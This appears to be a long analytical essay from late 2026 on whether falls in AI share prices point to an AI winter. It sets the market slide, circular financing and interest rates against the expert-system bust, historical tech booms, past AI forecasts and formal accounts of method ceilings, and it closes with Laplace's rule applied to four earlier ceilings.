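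Six days later the price was $106.45, according to *美股收评：三大指数集体收涨，Anthropic涨近16%*, a market report by the Chinese site TMTPost (钛媒体). This was its highest close up to then and 28% above the offer price. The same report puts the Nasdaq's loss for the whole of November at only 3.8%. But on 4 December the Nasdaq dropped another 2.4% after a report that Nvidia was delaying its quarterly accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

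### Why investors sold

Debt was one worry. In June, Hürriyet Daily News' *Should we fear an artificial intelligence bubble bust?* noted that the largest technology companies were now borrowing to build data centres, though only six months earlier they had been buying back shares, a sign of spare cash. According to Reuters, the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report in November said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The report called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

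In a "circular" deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the arrangement has paid anything yet. Both companies do well if the developer then sells enough of its service, but otherwise the chip maker loses its investment and a large customer at once. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 circular deals in October, according to *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The IMF warned that technology companies were using nearly $1 trillion in shares and debt to support about $1.4 trillion in promises of future revenue.

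Investors also saw revenue growing more slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing of 2 November. Even 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year, but the filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, which Anthropic can meet only if revenue keeps growing very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion in October and November, according to The Wall Street Journal, and worries about its revenue targets contributed to the fall on 4 December.

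Interest rates made all of this worse. The American government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and traders expected the central bank to raise rates the following week. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance and reduce what distant profits are worth today. If investors can earn 4% a year elsewhere, $100 of profit in ten years' time is worth 100/1.04¹⁰, or about $68, now. At 5% it is worth about $61. A company whose profits lie mostly in the 2030s can therefore lose about 9% of its value when interest rates rise by one percentage point, even without any news about its technology.

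Part of the fall in Nvidia's shares had causes specific to the company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left during a scandal, and Reuters reported that the American financial regulator was examining the company's accounting. Meanwhile, Nvidia reported very strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast. When it reinstated Huang on 23 November, the shares rose nearly 30% in a day, though they remained about a third below their peak. The part of the fall that his return reversed could not have been caused by a discovery about the limits of neural networks.

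Alphabet's shares fell partly because Google's "AI mode" was popular, which contributed to slower growth in its search advertising. A year earlier, *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) had argued that marketing vastly overrated what AI could do. Falling share prices don't confirm that argument, because it is about the models and needs evidence about what they can do.

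### How the boom differs from the 1980s

The expert-system boom is the obvious comparison, because the winter that followed it is the least disputed one.

| | 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Governments, including about $1 billion from DARPA over ten years, and companies that bought expert systems | Mostly technology companies, their shareholders and lenders |
| Revenue | A market of roughly $400 million a year, a tenth of what forecasters had expected | $17 billion in three months for Anthropic alone |
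| Use | 440 expert systems in business that a later survey could trace | 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI |

Even after adjusting for inflation, Anthropic now takes in as much revenue in a week as the whole AI market did in all of 1990. Usage figures are less comparable, since one expert system could serve a whole company and many of OpenAI's users pay nothing. Still, an industry with so many regular users is unlikely to lose its customers as quickly as Lisp machine makers did.

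In 1987 a single official at DARPA could make deep cuts in American AI research. Nobody has that power over the field today, but current funders depend on the same bond and share markets, so a shock there could make many of them cut back together. Governments also still affect AI funding indirectly. 虎嗅网's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, discusses an October essay in Foreign Affairs by the investor Ruchir Sharma, who argues that American government deficits support more than half of corporate profits. He expects a rise in long-term interest rates to burst the bubble, though he thinks the technology is real and will outlast it.

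### Some 200 earlier booms

The 1980s offer only one example of an investment boom. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical build-out, including British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026), published in the newsletter Exponential View, reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

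The proportion depends on what counts as a boom and as a bust. Nvidia's fall by 20 November was a bust if the cut-off is 40%, but not if it is 50%. Historians are also more likely to have written about a rush of investment that ended in ruin than about one that gradually became an ordinary industry, which would make busts look too common.

Technologies also fared very differently after their share prices crashed. People kept buying bicycles after the 1890s, at lower prices, whereas American utilities cancelled many nuclear plants and ordered almost no new ones for decades. Gildea's figures are therefore more useful for estimating the odds of a crash than for predicting what happens to the technology afterwards.

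Warren and Gildea think AI resembles past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for the construction. They think demand is different. Builders in earlier busts built before they had enough paying customers, but Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its current level.

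The 143% is reassuring only if the money comes from customers who will keep paying. When an AI developer rents computing power with money raised from investors, the data centre's owner counts the payments as revenue, but they will stop if investors stop funding the developer.

### How a crash could slow research

A developer that spends more than it earns has to sell shares or borrow. If its share price halves, it must sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and lenders will probably ask for higher interest. Computing is the easiest large cost to cut, but cutting it would leave researchers with less computing for training models and for experiments to find better algorithms. Start-ups would suffer first, because most have no profits. For example, *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (Huxiu, 2026), which uses its own database of 914 AI companies, reports that funding for start-ups that automate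 office work fell from $5.1 billion in 2021 to an average of less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years.

If algorithms keep becoming about six times as efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer that lost half its computing would make up for the loss in roughly ln 2/ln 6 years, or about four and a half months. The true delay would be longer, because the search for better algorithms also uses computing. A cut of nine-tenths would take more than 15 months to make up even if it did not slow that search, and a developer that went bankrupt might never recover.

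Several things would limit the damage. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have profitable businesses besides AI and can postpone projects without closing, which few internet companies could do in 2000. That protection has weakened, however, as Amazon reported a plunge in free cash flow in October. Data centres and chips would survive their owners' bankruptcy, and a university or a rival could rent them at a lower price, though chips go out of date much faster than railway lines. Researchers also move to other employers. Of the 97 companies in Huxiu's database that have closed or changed hands since 2023, 70% were taken over or merged.

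Investment can also recover after a fall. Investment in self-driving cars fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, by Huxiu's count, and reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Private investment in AI as a whole fell by 28% between 2021 and 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that decline.

### Whether this is an AI winter

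Spending on AI research had not fallen by early December 2026, as far as the available figures show. Developers do not publish complete research budgets, so the best substitute is how much money they raised. Huxiu's figures for companies that build leading models, in 2025 dollars, are:

| Year | Money raised |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $18 billion |
| 2024 | $29.9 billion |
| 2025 | $93.1 billion |
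| 2026, to November | $294.2 billion |

Even if the last figure includes all the money from Anthropic's flotation, the rest is more than twice the total for 2025. Some of this money will pay for serving customers rather than research. Much of it arrived before October, so these figures would not yet show a cut that began in the autumn. Research spending usually falls some time after share prices do, because companies have already signed contracts for chips and buildings.

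An AI winter involves years of low funding and interest. After the boom of the 1980s, for example, attendance at the main American AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. AI share prices fell over six weeks in autumn 2026 and partly recovered, but funding that year was at a record high, so this was not a winter. It could still turn out to be the start of one. If so, developers would raise much less money in 2027 and 2028, companies would cancel chip orders, and interest in the field would drop.

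## Arguments for and against predicting limits from past cycles

People who doubt that large language models will keep improving often argue that AI researchers have promised too much and hit ceilings before, so they will again. Optimists cite the same history to argue that AI got past its earlier ceilings, so it will get past the next one. Both sides are generalising from a few cases that differ in important ways.

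### Simon's forecasts

In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that Simon and Newell were extremely well informed.

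In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines were still far from this in 1980, when XCON, one of the most successful AI programs, could configure only one model of computer.

Later writers have made the forecast sound even bolder. According to Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* in Communications of the ACM, Simon predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that Simon expected people to go on working because of comparative advantage. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving a digger, its owner will use it for bookkeeping and hire someone to drive the digger. Simon's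 forecast was therefore less extreme about jobs, but he was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

Muehlhauser also found plenty of doubters. In a 1961 discussion, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components share each function. At the same event, John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, told McCarthy he was "not at all converted" to McCarthy's optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

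Muehlhauser thinks the hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, specialised expert systems. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. If he is right, there was only one long episode of overconfidence about human-level AI before the present boom, and one is too few to establish a pattern.

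The need for funding is still a reason to expect overconfidence in any boom. Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, writes that researchers in the first two booms rarely kept the promises they needed to make to get funding. The heads of AI companies have a similar incentive today. That is a good reason to discount their predictions, but it does not show that their systems are near a limit.

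### Studies of past forecasts

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Expert predictions contradicted each other considerably, and looked no different from non-expert predictions or from predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

The sample is less varied than its size suggests, and people who talk to each other tend to make similar mistakes. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a closely related collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

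Poor forecasting also weakens predictions of a ceiling. Predicting that language models will stall by 2028 requires as much knowledge of future research as predicting that they will match people by then.

Experts may do better on narrower questions. Levermore (2023) compared a 2016 survey of AI experts with later events and took the results as slight evidence that experts can tell which areas will advance fastest. Text generation and programming had advanced faster than the experts had expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Some recent forecasts have also been too pessimistic, unlike Simon's. Just before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035.

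### Demonstrations that did not generalise

The sceptics' case is stronger when it rests on demonstrations. The perceptron of 1958 told squares on the left from squares on the right, the translation program of 1954 handled selected sentences, and SHRDLU answered questions about simulated blocks. None worked nearly as well under ordinary conditions. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes described a "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that a useful thinking machine will follow. In many cases the second step required an impossibly large amount of computation because of the combinatorial explosion.

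Haigh noticed the problem when he was a student in the early 1990s. His database exercises were small versions of methods that worked on real problems, but the AI search methods he learned would have failed in serious use. IBM's Watson is a later example. It won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but IBM lost billions of dollars trying to build a healthcare business on it.

In most of these cases, the easy version of a task left out what made the full version hard. Researchers can check, task by task, whether the same is true of a language model. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved, was not a toy problem. But much office work, unlike a proof, has no definite goal and can't be checked by a program, so success in mathematics is limited evidence that a model can do it.

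### Hendler's conditions for a winter

Hendler (2008), in *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, asked whether the field was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the three conditions that Hendler blamed for the winter of the 1980s:

- **Cuts in public funding.** The American government reduced its support in the 1970s. Projects it had already approved continued, so the effects came five to ten years later.
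- **Disowned successes.** Expert systems were doing well in industry, but AI researchers turned away from them towards topics on which they had made less progress.
- **Cheap hardware.** Computers that could run AI programs became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power in research.

Wilson thinks these conditions are too subjective for anyone to say firmly whether they hold now. Public funding matters less than it did, because companies pay for most of the work. Researchers have not disowned language models. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) counted the papers at a leading AI conference with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title. There was one in 2022 and 264 in 2025. Cheap hardware can also help the field. It ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but cheap graphics processors later revived neural networks.

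Hendler's conditions might help predict a loss of funding. Even if all three held, that would not show that language models had reached their limits.

### Bottou's reading of *Perceptrons*

Bottou, a machine-learning researcher, wants to know what Minsky and Papert understood that researchers missed in the 1960s and again in the 1980s. In 2017 he thought that deep-learning researchers were probably missing it too. He thinks it is a mistake to keep asking instead whether *Perceptrons* killed research on neural networks.

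His talk *Perceptrons Revisited* (2015), which led to the foreword, contrasted the perceptron, as a machine, with an algorithm. It also discussed building on the work of others. Programmers often sort lists, for example, with code that somebody else wrote, without knowing how it works. In the 1980s, by contrast, neural-network researchers usually started each task from random weights, so nothing that NETtalk had learned about pronunciation could help a network that read digits.

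In his summary of the talk, Bottou connects this theme with foundation models, large networks that one developer trains and many others adapt. Language models can also call ordinary programs, such as calculators and proof checkers. Developers have therefore filled at least part of the gap since 2017, so his warning from that year is weak evidence of a ceiling in 2026. But he was right to look for a particular ability that all three generations of networks lacked.

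### Haigh's comparison, tested against 2026

The main argument against the analogy is that each ceiling belonged to a particular design and to the computers of its day. In January 2025 Haigh published a table of twelve comparisons between twentieth-century and twenty-first-century AI. It lists eight differences and four similarities: both kinds of AI are hyped, need the fastest computers, cover an arbitrary collection of technologies and have only a loose connection to human thought. Some of the comparisons have held up better than others since then.

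| Twentieth century | Twenty-first century | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the fastest computers | The same | True for training the leading models |
| An arbitrary collection of technologies | The same | Less true, since one model can translate, write software and prove theorems |
| Government funded | Investor funded | True, but customers now pay large sums too |
| Heuristic search | Statistical prediction | Partly out of date, since models also search by making many attempts and choosing among them |
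| Humans formulate rules | System trains itself on data | Mostly true, though people still choose the problems and write many of the checks |
| Rarely applied outside the laboratory | Widely applied on large technology platforms | True, and use has grown |
| Criticised as empty hype | Criticised as all-powerful, biased and under the control of oligarchs | Critics make both complaints |

Only some of these differences affect what the systems can do. The change from hand-written rules to training matters most, because expert systems reached their ceiling when people could not write and update rules fast enough. The entries on hype and funding are more useful for predicting an AI winter.

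Haigh wrote in the same column that few companies had shown major savings from generative AI, and that faith in a future general intelligence was driving investment. That view is harder to defend now that Anthropic has taken in $17 billion in three months. Customers who keep paying presumably find the systems useful, so these are more than laboratory demonstrations. But a useful technology can still reach a ceiling. DEC kept using XCON for years, although expert systems never became the general technology their promoters had expected.

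Senator gives another reason to separate a technology from its market. Database software absorbed the methods of expert systems, but the four best-known companies that specialised in building such systems, including IntelliCorp, all disappeared. He says a boom can end in disillusionment, in a gradual return to realistic expectations, or in success that transforms the world. He considers all three possible for language models and deliberately leaves aside the debate about whether they can reason. His comparison is therefore useful to people who fund or sell AI, but it cannot show where the technology's limits are.

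### "The Mathematics of AI Winters"

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, try to put the link between winters and ceilings on a formal footing. They consider three constraints on an AI method:

1. **Representation.** The method cannot represent some of the tasks, even approximately.
2. **Computation.** Finding good settings is too hard in the worst case, or costs more computing than is available.
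3. **Statistics.** There are too few examples for any mathematical guarantee that the method will work on new cases.

They say a method is in a "winter regime" when at least two of the constraints apply at once. Their central proposition is that such a method must have at least one of three problems: errors that no training can remove, training that is too expensive, or guarantees too weak to be useful.

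The proposition is true but adds little, because each problem more or less restates one of the constraints. A one-layer network that cannot represent exclusive-or will make errors on it whether or not the network is also hard to train. One constraint is therefore enough to produce one of the problems, so the proof does not need to require two. The paper acknowledges that it reorganises known results and does not prove a new limit.

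| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A one-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or | Proved |
| Deciding whether a network of three threshold units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete | Proved, for the hardest sets of examples |
| Error signals shrink exponentially with depth | Proved, if the weights and slopes are small enough |
| Such constraints contributed to past winters | Interpretation |
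| Scaling laws and other recent findings help explain how current systems escaped the constraints | Interpretation, after the event |

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar say that no theorem caused a winter by itself. They describe their combination of constraints as necessary for the kind of collapse seen in past winters, but they do not prove this, and the history fits it loosely. For example, they associate the perceptron's limit with a winter in the 1970s, although two of the main American groups had left neural networks by about 1966 and it is disputed whether the field as a whole had a winter in the 1970s.

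The statistical constraint is also a poor guide to which methods fail. The paper estimates that a network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million labelled examples for classical theory to guarantee an error rate on new cases within five percentage points of its training error rate. LeCun's digit-reading network of 1989 was about that size and learned from about 7,000 digits. It had no such guarantee, yet its successors went into commercial use. Computational limits can mislead in the same way. The paper puts the number of possible lines of play in chess at about 10¹²³, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov while examining only a tiny fraction of them.

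Today's language models are also hard to train in the worst case, and classical theory gives no useful guarantee for networks of their size. A strict reading of the definition would therefore put them in a winter regime too. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar think that modern systems avoid this regime in practice, partly because their error falls predictably as they grow. They may be right, but their evidence comes from measuring the systems, and no one could have predicted from the definition alone which methods would succeed.

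### "Every wall has fallen"

The optimists' argument depends on what counts as overcoming a limit. A one-layer perceptron still cannot compute exclusive-or. Researchers got past that limit by adding layers, and they got past the limits of hand-written translation rules by training networks on text. In both cases machines eventually did the task, but with a different method. Similarly, researchers might one day overcome a weakness of language models by replacing them, which would do little for a company that had invested in language models.

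The argument also leaves out approaches that never recovered, such as Lisp machines. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a less familiar example, the Semantic Web, which was a plan published in 2001 to label information on the web so that programs could reason about it. Research on it boomed for about ten years and then faded from view. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 published illustrations of AI's booms and winters, and none included the Semantic Web, so anyone who counts cases from such illustrations will miss some failures.

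Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, are harder to classify. In 1996 one researcher warned that companies that ignored them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but in 1999 he co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. Agents based on language models are now in everyday use. This history is a recovery after 25 years if one counts the idea, or a failure followed by something new if one counts the original method.

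The argument also leaves open how long a limit will last. Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the *Nature* article on backpropagation, and forty between the ALPAC report and the launch of Google Translate in 2006. A company that borrows to build a data centre today could go bankrupt long before such a limit was overcome.

### Laplace's rule and four cases

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from a few cases. It assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success and that, before any evidence, all values of that chance are equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the probability that the next case will succeed is

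(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule effectively adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of successes never produces an estimate of 100%.

If a ceiling counts as lifted when the same line of research later got well past it, three of the four past ceilings lifted. Neural networks recovered from the perceptron's limits and again from the difficulties of the 1990s, and machine translation recovered after ALPAC, but expert systems did not become the route to general intelligence. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, that the next ceiling will lift, though small changes to the list change this estimate a good deal.

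| Change to the list | Ceilings lifted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| Leave out machine translation, because its method changed completely | 2 of 3 | 60% |
| Count machine translation as a failure for the same reason | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Leave out expert systems, because their problems were partly managerial | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Add the Semantic Web as a failure | 3 of 5 | 57% |
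| Add the first version of ARC-AGI as a success | 4 of 5 | 71% |

All of these choices are defensible, and they produce estimates from 50% to 80%. Even if everyone agreed on the original four, the evidence would be thin. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true probability lies between 34% and 92%.

The cases also fail the rule's requirement that they be independent. Backpropagation, large collections of data and cheap processors were the main causes of all three recoveries. If the recoveries count as a single success, the record is one success in two cases and the estimate falls to 50%. More importantly, language models already use all three remedies, so if they reach a ceiling, researchers may need a new one. The formula cannot take this difference from the earlier cases into account.

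### Shared causes

An analogy with the past is informative when the same cause limits both the old and new systems. For example, proofs show that perceptrons and some simplified transformers cannot compute parity because their answers depend on too few of the inputs. Once researchers know the cause, they can work out which other tasks may be a problem and which design changes might help.

Similar moods are much less informative. Bold promises, disappointed customers and falling share prices accompanied the decline of expert systems, but also the dot-com crash, during which internet use kept growing.

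Anyone who expects language models to stall as expert systems did should therefore look for the same cause in language models. XCON needed specialists to supply its knowledge, their rules about disk drives were no help with any other subject, and the rules soon went out of date. Developers of language models also pay specialists to write problems and judge answers. Researchers could measure how many hours of this work it takes to improve a model in a new field, whether the improvement carries over to other fields, and how long it lasts. The comparison with XCON would be a serious warning if every field needed its own specialists indefinitely, but much weaker if training a model on law also made it better at accounting.
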